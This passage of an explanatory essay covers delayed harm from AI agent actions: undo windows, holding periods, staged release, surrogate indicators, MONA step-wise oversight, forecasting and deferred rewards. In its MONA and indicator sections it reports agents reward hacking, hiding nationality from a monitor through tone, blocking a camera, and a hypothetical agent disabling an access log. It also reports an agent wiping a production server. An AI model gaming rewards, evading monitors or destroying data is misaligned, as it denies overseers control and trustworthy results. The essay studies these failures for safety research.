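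In POLAR, a tool can count as reversible only while some condition holds. This is the closest thing to an undo window. Kang and colleagues' program checks the condition when the agent is about to act, but accounting for harm that appears late requires predicting whether the condition will still hold when somebody discovers the mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) mentions cancellation windows for transactions and adds a "pausable" class, but gives no durations.

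Some designs let an agent's actions be undone only until the task ends. In *CoAgent* (2026), before each tool runs, it saves whatever would be needed to undo its action, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. The system clears this saved data when the agent's session commits its work. That suits the paper's subject, conflicts between agents working at the same time, but the data would no longer be available to undo a harm that appeared after the commit.

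### Eight actions

The table below applies the rule. The 48-hour figure comes from Railway, the 30 days is an assumed setting, and the times for the access key and the domain name come from the invented examples above. The other times are rough estimates for an ordinary firm, and real cases would vary widely.

| Action | Harm first shows after | Noticing and repair take | Undo window | Recoverable once harm shows? | Main precaution |
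|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a live database on Railway | Minutes | Hours | 48 hours | Yes | Holding period |
| Delete a rarely used file that stays in a bin for 30 days | 2 months | 1 day | 30 days | No | Longer holding period |
| Send a public post containing confidential figures | Minutes | Hours | None | No | Approval beforehand |
| Wire money to the wrong account | Minutes | 2 weeks | Hours, until the bank sends it | No | Approval, then a holding period |
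| Grant standing access with a permanent key | 8 months | 3 weeks | Until the first abuse | No | Scheduled inspection |
| Add a software dependency that later turns malicious | 6 months | 3 weeks | Until the malicious version runs | No | Holding period for updates, scheduled inspection |
| Change a lending rule | 3 to 18 months | 2 months | For each loan, until the bank pays it out | No | Staged release |
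| Turn off a domain name's renewal | 11 months | 1 day | 12 months, with a grace period | Yes, after a short outage | Scheduled inspection |

The domain name has the longest window and one of the longest delays, and the firm can still get it back. The public post has almost no delay, and nobody can recall it. Whether the lending rule is reversible depends on what counts as the effect. A bank can restore the old rule in a minute, but that does not cancel the loans it has already made. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends describing an undo by its consequences, and notes that restoring a local file does not retract a published release.

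### Approval for the few, holding for the rest

Approval beforehand suits actions that become irreversible almost immediately and whose danger a reviewer can see at the time. For example, a reviewer can spot confidential figures in a post before it goes out. Approval of a lending rule adds less protection than it appears to, because the reviewer can't see the eventual default rate.

The number of approvals depends heavily on which actions a firm requires a person to approve. If an agent makes 500 tool calls a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a person who approves only the irreversible calls gets four requests a day. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded office and customer service tasks under a policy that requires approval for everything from R2 upwards. The policy would have paused about 22% of the calls in harmless runs, which is 109 a day for an agent making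 500 calls. A reviewer can reasonably read four requests a day carefully, but may soon stop paying attention if there are 109.

A holding period delays the irreversible part of an action. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds an outgoing effect until the moment it would become irreversible, and only then decides whether to release it. Meanwhile, the agent continues as if the effect had happened, and may have to discard that work later. The method cannot hold a request whose answer the agent needs, such as a request for a web page.

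For a delay to help, somebody also has to learn something during it. Holding an email for two days does not reveal much, because the recipient has not seen it. Railway's delay works better because the customer loses access to the data at once while the company keeps a copy, so the customer notices the loss before it becomes permanent. Similarly, system administrators switch off an old server for a month before wiping it, to see whether anyone complains.

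A firm can learn whether a new software package is safe by waiting while others use it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity test, PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, so a firm that waited three days before installing any new package would have avoided it. If every firm waited, none would learn from the others' experience, though security companies would still scan new packages. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so those would need an exception.

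Holding an action also has a drawback, because the world can change in the meantime. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a saved copy of some data after it has passed validation. If the copy fails a later validation before the agent acts, promoting it is no longer safe. A program can cancel the action whenever the record has changed, but that also blocks it after harmless changes, such as an audit note. It is better to recheck the specific condition the action depends on.

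A firm must also decide what happens if nobody answers. In *Right to History* (2026), an action on hold counts as rejected when its time limit expires, and the agent can work on other things while it waits. Rejection is a sensible default for a deletion or a new access key, but it is less safe for an insurance payment, where doing nothing also causes harm.

### Staged release

A lending rule needs a different precaution because neither a reviewer nor a short wait can show how borrowers will behave. The bank can first apply the rule to a small share of applicants and wait for their outcomes.

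Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, 6% of borrowers default within 18 months under the old rule, and the new rule would raise this to 12%. By the standard sample-size formula, the bank needs about 350 loans under each rule to detect the difference reliably. If it uses the new rule for 5% of its loans, it reaches 350 in seven months. It then stops using the new rule and waits 18 months for the outcomes of the last loans. The trial takes just over two years and causes about 21 extra defaults.

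If the bank had used the new rule for everybody, it would have made 18,000 loans by the time the first month's borrowers completed their 18 months. Those loans would lead to about 1,080 extra defaults. The real gap would be smaller, because the bank would notice missed payments earlier, but staging would still limit most of the damage.

For a staged release to catch a problem, each stage has to last longer than the problem takes to appear. Software companies often release a change to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, sometimes within days. This works well for catching crashes, but a dependency that turns malicious after six months would pass every stage and reach all users in the first week.

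Holding back a new rule for two years also has a downside, because the rule might be better than the old one. If it had halved defaults instead, the bank would have lost money by waiting, and more of its borrowers would have defaulted. Staged release makes most sense when the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain, or when the firm can easily run the old and new versions side by side.

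### When delay helps

Actions with immediate consequences can be as bad as any with delayed ones, so the table counts against treating delay as the most important dimension. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. Months of work were lost at once, so a shorter delay could not have helped.

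A simple formula shows where delay enters. If an action causes harm H with probability p, and people prevent or reverse the harm in time with probability q, then

expected loss = p·H·(1 − q).

Delay can raise or lower q, depending on whether the problem is visible before it causes harm. Suppose a deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying $1 million worth of data that has no backup. Its expected loss is $1,000. Suppose also that a permanent key has a 1% chance of leading to a $200,000 breach. If nobody looks for such keys, the expected loss is $2,000, twice that of the deletion. If weekly inspections find and remove 95% of the dangerous keys before anyone abuses them, the expected loss falls to $100.

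The eight months before the breach are an advantage if the firm inspects its keys, because it has more time to find the problem than if the key were abused within an hour. The firm can likewise renew its domain name in time, because the expiry date is public and reminders arrive beforehand. When harm builds gradually, as with a slow rise in missed loan payments, the bank can learn from the early cases that more may follow.

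The most worrying actions have a long delay, give no visible sign, and cannot be reversed. A long delay also lets an agent repeat the same mistake many times before anyone learns of it, which the formula for a single action does not account for. Delay is therefore worth recording alongside stakes and reversibility.

People may also waste the time that a delay gives them. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. Raters generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when others were more thorough or did more to prevent a recurrence. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If managers share this preference, they may revoke the one key that caused a breach and never look for others that could be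 abused later.

Li and colleagues used these judgements to train a model that ranks an agent's repair plans, and human evaluators preferred the resulting repairs. But their method starts after something else has detected the harm, so it can shorten only the correction time.

### Safe steps that do harm together

Actions that are reversible on their own can be irreversible together. If an agent deletes a database, it can restore it from the backup, and if it deletes only the backup, it can make a new one from the database, but if it deletes both, the data is lost. Emptying a file bin similarly makes every earlier deletion permanent, although it looks like tidying up.

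POLAR's rule of scoring a sequence by its weakest step might not catch this pair of deletions, because the tested version does not simulate how the first step changes the situation for the second. If the agent proposed the deletions one at a time, the program would update its record of the system's state after the first. It could then block the second, provided someone had specified that a backup is replaceable only while the original exists.

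Other sequences are harmful because of what the agent has learned along the way. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the instruction is harmless and so is every screen, but the combination is not:

harm(instruction) = false
harm(screen i) = false, for every i
harm(instruction and all screens) = true.

For example, one page might mention a colleague's nut allergy and another might list the ingredients of the lunch the agent is about to order. The risky step is a single irreversible confirmation, which comes after a dozen or so ordinary steps. Each task also has a safe version that differs in one fact, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything.

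Harm from a series of individually plausible actions seems common in coding work. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, it occurred in 21.0% of valid runs on average, ranging from 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model. The benchmark is designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

Repeating a safe action can also do harm. If an agent pays an invoice and the confirmation gets lost, it may pay again. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures how well agents recover from faults separately from how well they do the task, found severe duplicate effects when confirmations went missing. It has only 12 groups of tasks, so it provides little evidence about which kinds of work are most at risk. Giving each payment a unique number, and having the bank ignore any second request with that number, prevents duplicate payments without relying on the agent's judgement.

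Waghmare and Sufi's program includes a partial defence against sequences of actions that leak data. Once an agent has read data in a session, any action that could send data out becomes R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of attacks on an agent, this rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 cases that the researchers could trace. A simpler rule that required approval for every write would have paused 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule required only nine more approvals than the simpler one. But it caught the 11 additional cases only because it treated a request for a web page as a possible leak, and the recordings came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

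Anthropic's figure of 0.8% cannot include any of these cases, because the company could only judge each tool call in isolation. The true share of irreversible outcomes could be higher even if every judgement was correct. A firm can cheaply guard against sequences that destroy their own means of recovery by keeping backups, old versions and logs where the agent has no permission to delete them, so that no later step can shorten an undo window that people are relying on.

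## Training and judging without waiting for the outcome

Backups and holding periods limit the damage while an outcome is unknown, but the developer also has to decide how to train the agent in the meantime. The developer can train on an early indicator, judge the agent's steps instead of its results, forecast the outcome, or hold back part of the reward until the outcome is known.

### Early indicators

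Economists face the same wait when they want to know how a job-training programme affects employment over a decade. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early indicators into one proxy. They start from old records that contain both the indicators and the late outcome, and estimate

index(s, x) = average late outcome of people with indicators s and starting characteristics x.

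They then run an experiment with the new programme, measure only the indicators, and calculate

late effect = average index with the programme − average index without it.

The experiment has to compare similar people, usually by assigning them at random, and the relationship in the old records has to hold for the new group too. The assumption that researchers dispute most is surrogacy, which requires the programme to affect the late outcome only through the indicators. If Y is the late outcome and W is 1 for people in the programme and 0 for everyone else, then

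P(Y | s, x, W = 1) = P(Y | s, x, W = 0).

In words, two people with the same indicators and characteristics must have the same prospects, whether or not they took part.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set those late results aside and built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other Californian sites.

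| Data used | Effect on employment so far (points) | Late effect estimated by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so extrapolating from the first 18 months would have put it at nearly twice its actual size. The index's estimate was close to the true effect because the old records showed how much of an early gain usually lasts.

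However, the researchers could tell that 18 months of data were enough only because they had all nine years of results. The three-month index was badly wrong, and they could not have detected the error from three months of data. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest a public library of indices that have matched late outcomes in earlier studies, though it would have no entry for a new kind of agent action.

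Online companies have a lot of experience with early indicators, since large platforms run over 10,000 experiments a year and most last a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

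In two exceptions, the early signal favoured low-quality content that people later tired of. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, which cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but raised it after three months.

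An index can still be much better than a raw early result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the two as ways to choose how a firm should treat its customers. A rule trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the firm's existing practice. A rule trained on the index did better, and from the second month on, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

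### An agent that improves only the indicator

An agent in training would try to raise the index, which nobody in Riverside was doing. Its attempts to do so can break the surrogacy assumption even if the assumption held in the old data.

Suppose a firm wants to train its repair agent to avoid breaches without waiting eight months for each result. It uses a security scanner's warnings as its indicator. Of past repairs, 1% of those without a warning led to a breach, compared with 5% of those with one. The scanner gives no warning for 60% of the agent's repairs, so the index correctly gives a breach rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%.

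The firm then rewards the agent for a low index. The agent could learn to stop creating permanent keys, or it could learn to split each key between two files so that the scanner no longer recognizes it. Split keys are just as easy to abuse and harder for engineers to find, so the risk in those repairs rises from 5% to 6%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs with no warning | 60% | 100% |
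| Breach rate according to the index | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| True breach rate | 2.6% | 3.0% |

The risk of a breach after a clean scan used to be 1% and is now 3%. The agent's new habit affects breaches in a way that the scan doesn't measure, which violates the surrogacy assumption. By the standard sample-size formula, the firm would need to follow about 760 repairs with clean scans from before training and 760 from after it to detect the change reliably, and it would have to wait to see whether breaches occurred.

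Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem, which one participant called "metric gaming". Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity then no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before.

Using more indicators makes this harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement without raising sales. Also measuring how long people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. The firm could count the permanent keys in its cloud provider's list. Splitting a key between files would not change that count, and it is a better indicator than scanner warnings because a breach of this kind needs a live key. The firm would still have to follow some repairs to the end. The platform experts agreed that nothing can replace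 a well-run long experiment.

### Judging each step

In process-based feedback, a person or another model scores the steps of an agent's work, such as each line of a mathematical solution. A reviewer can object to a permanent key on the day the agent creates it, whatever the tests show. But if the training procedure adds up the scores, the agent can still learn to take an early step that makes it easier to score well on later ones.

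Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards.

MONA favours the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer understands and approves of. The overseer must not base A on what actually happened after the action.

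Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the agent's program passes all of the simple tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, which gives 1.9 for simple tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours simple tests. When MONA trains the first step, it counts only that step's reward, which is 0.9 for both, so it favours neither. If the overseer also gives a bonus for thoroughness, MONA favours thorough tests.

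The researchers ran this experiment with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. The researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what it learned.

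In a second experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend, using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor detected almost none of this, even though the agent's decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as accurate as possible without it.

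The third was a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. But it can block the camera with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original project's figures for agents with a small neural network. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

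### What step-by-step judgement costs

Training with MONA yields less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, but some could have come from real skill. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored each move would probably have taught AlphaGo not to play it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

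A poor overseer further reduces how well the agent does its task. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents had a tiny fraction of the original training, so the result reflects undertraining more than the method. Preventing cheating is also easy when an agent rarely does anything useful.

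MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. An agent can still flatter a user or write code that hardcodes the expected test answers. This is a serious limitation for harm that appears late, because an agent can create a permanent key in a single step. If the overseer doesn't know that such keys are dangerous, an agent trained with MONA will learn to create them.

Cheating returned in the loan experiment when Farquhar and colleagues let the overseer see what followed from an action. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision maker and based approval on the resulting decision. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to feedback based on simulated outcomes and prefer an overseer who predicts the outcome unaided, which makes the method depend on how good those predictions are.

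### Forecasting consequences

A forecaster can state a probability on the first day, and a firm can score it once the outcome arrives. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

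(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief. One outcome reveals little about a forecaster, however. Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, points out that about 30% of events with a well-calibrated forecast of 70% will fail to happen.

The Brier score is a weak guide to rare harms. Suppose a breach has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. That forecast is ten times too low, but its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of an honest forecast. Cross entropy, which also rewards honest forecasts, uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The same forecast's expected cross entropy is about 25% worse, so cross entropy is the better choice for rare harms.

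Developers can also train forecasters on outcomes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, gave a language model only the information available before an event and rewarded its forecast according to what later happened. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error halved, and it beat a model about seven times its size. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a version of this training that runs every day on newly resolved events, and the forecasts generally improved over eight days.

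Developers can do this quickly because history supplies millions of events with known outcomes. But *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This matters for safety because a forecaster that rounds small risks down to zero would approve the shortcut in the earlier coding example, where a 0.4% risk of the late loss was enough to make it a bad choice.

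AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has since compared AI systems with current human forecasters and found a similar result. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

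### Forecasting the effect of an action

An overseer needs to know what will happen both if the agent acts and if it doesn't. This is harder than predicting events. For example, a forecaster can be right about most medical trials by knowing how patients with a given disease usually fare, without knowing anything about the drug.

*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) compares forecasts of registered trials made with and without knowledge of the treatment. Knowing the treatment barely helped two smaller models, which each had a skill score of 0.08 with a range that included zero. A larger model scored 0.25 on outcomes measured on a continuous scale, but some of the results may have been in its training data. Too few trials reported after that data ended to rule this out.

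*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids that problem by using results released after the models' cut-off dates. The models read researchers' study plans and predicted the size of many different effects with small errors. This is the best evidence so far that models can forecast what an intervention will do. But economists study interventions that somebody thought worth testing and describe them carefully in advance, while an agent's four-minute repair has no such plan.

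A firm's records of how its agents' past actions turned out should help it forecast the results of new ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted how much untried changes would improve AI systems. Giving the models records of earlier experiments in the same setting improved their rankings of the changes in all five settings.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions. Some agents already use a second model to predict each action's consequences, and *SafePred* (2026) reports that this helps them avoid risks that appear later in a task. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found inconsistent results, only partly because the predictions were inaccurate. Agents also did not always base their decisions on the predictions, and they sometimes broke safety rules later in the task even when each prediction had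 been checked. Both papers concern effects within one task, so neither shows whether an agent can foresee a breach eight months away.

Selective labels are also a problem when scoring forecasts about actions, because a firm that revokes a key after a pessimistic forecast never learns whether the forecast was right. As with loans, the firm could test its forecasts by letting a few low-stakes actions go ahead regardless of what was predicted.

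### Holding back the reward

Employers can address the delay more directly by paying later. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, analyse contracts for work whose consequences appear gradually. Waiting gives the employer better information, but employees prefer money now and may need it to live on. Their earlier paper *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2014) applies the idea to bankers, who can show immediately that they have won a customer, while evidence of how carefully they checked that customer emerges over time.

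Suppose a loan officer makes 20 loans. If the officer is careful, each loan has a 0.5% chance of default within six months and a 2% chance within 18 months. If the officer is careless, the chances are 2.5% and 10%.

| | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no defaults, careful officer | 90% | 67% |
| Chance of no defaults, careless officer | 60% | 12% |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 5.5 |

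The ratio shows how strongly a clean record indicates careful work. Hoffmann and colleagues use such likelihood ratios to measure the benefit of waiting. Suppose careful work takes effort that the officer values at $3,000, so a bonus for a clean record has to raise the officer's expected pay by at least that much. Suppose also that the officer wants 10% more for each year of waiting. The bank would then pay about $9,400 on average with a bonus at six months and about $4,200 with one at 18 months, so waiting is worthwhile despite the officer's impatience.

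The part of the theory about information applies unchanged to AI agents. An agent's clean record after eight months is better evidence than one after a day, and the same ratios measure how much better.

The drawbacks of delay are different for AI agents, because a model has no rent to pay. In their 2017 draft, Hoffmann and colleagues also find that employers should pay sooner if the employee has a better alternative, and a model has no other employer to go to. A developer who waits loses time to learn, and the agent may have changed before the reward arrives. The theory's advice about payment dates therefore doesn't carry over either. *Only time will tell*, a working-paper version, shows that an employee who is impatient but indifferent to risk should be paid on at most two dates, but that result comes from weighing the information gained by waiting against the employee's impatience.

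A bonus due in 18 months can make a loan officer careful from the first day, because the officer understands the contract and looks ahead, but reinforcement learning changes a model only once the reward arrives. A model that understood its training might behave well in anticipation of the reward, but it would then be planning for distant rewards, which some researchers consider dangerous in itself.

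A developer can avoid some of the wait by combining a forecast with a late correction. In the coding example, the shortcut scores 1 on the tests and has a 5% chance of losing 50. If a forecaster puts the risk at 3%, the provisional reward is 1 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.5, which already favours careful work at 0.8. After 90 days the developer adds 1.5 if nothing went wrong and subtracts 48.5 if the loss occurred. The average correction is

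0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 48.5 = −1,

which brings the total to the true value of −1.5. The agent learns most of the lesson on the first day, and the delay affects only the forecaster's error. The correction would still be noisy.

Deferred pay works much better for the companies that sell agents than for the agents themselves. A customer could hold back part of the fee for a year and keep it if the agent's work caused a breach. The seller can look ahead and needs the money, so the theory behind deferred pay fully applies to it.

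### The dispute over distant outcomes

A return that stops at the end of an episode leaves out later consequences. Rewarding an agent for what happens months later would correct this, but it might also teach the agent long-range strategies that people cannot understand. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that agents which plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

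The argument for using distant outcomes is that every other method here depends on somebody's present beliefs about an indicator, a step or a probability. If those beliefs are wrong, only the outcome can correct them. Facebook's quality rules looked harmful to activity after a month but useful after two years. Shoppers gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings lower marks once they saw what they had bought. Both results come from real users and show that early judgements can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

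The evidence on the other side is more artificial. In the grid game, cheating became more likely as Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the period over which the agent optimized. The loan agent learned to hide information from a monitor in an episode of only two steps. These experiments show that rewarding later results can produce strategies that overseers miss, but not that the danger keeps growing over months or that an agent would resist being switched off. Cohen and colleagues rely on theory for those claims. If they are right that tests would miss the behaviour, the lack of examples is only weak evidence against them.

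Short-sighted training doesn't rule out cheating either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only one incentive to cheat, and that a model may pursue long-term goals it acquired in some other way.

The two sides are partly talking about different horizons. An agent that spends four minutes on a repair takes the same number of steps whether its reward arrives that afternoon or eight months later, and it has little opportunity to influence events in between. An agent that runs a company for eight months could influence what happens throughout that time, including how people measure the result. Delay by itself may therefore be less dangerous than a long period of action. But a short task can still be unsafe. The loan agent learned to manipulate the fixed decision maker with a single summary.

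How easily the agent can tamper with the measurement seems more important. Suppose a firm subtracts 50 from the reward for every breach it records within 90 days. Careful work earns 0.8 on the tests and leaves a 1% risk of a breach, so its average reward is 0.3. An agent that takes the shortcut and also switches off the access log earns the full 1, because the firm never records the breach, however long it waits. An overseer who judged the steps would probably object to switching off the log, even with no idea of what might happen later.

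The case for training on outcomes is stronger when outsiders report them, as with a missed loan payment or a cardholder's complaint, because the agent has less to tamper with. For other outcomes, a developer could use late results to improve the forecaster or the overseer's rules instead of rewarding the agent directly. This is a compromise, since an agent trained against a forecaster can still learn to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a forecaster who predicts the agent's measured reward, rather than the real harm, may endorse a trick that raises that reward without recognizing it as a trick.

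Researchers could test much of this in a simulation instead of waiting months. They could separately vary how many steps the agent takes, how late its reward arrives and whether it can alter the record of the result. If cheating increases with the delay even when the agent takes few steps and cannot alter the record, delayed rewards are dangerous in themselves. If cheating increases only with the number of steps or with access to the record, developers could train on late outcomes more safely by limiting the number of steps and preventing the agent from altering the record.
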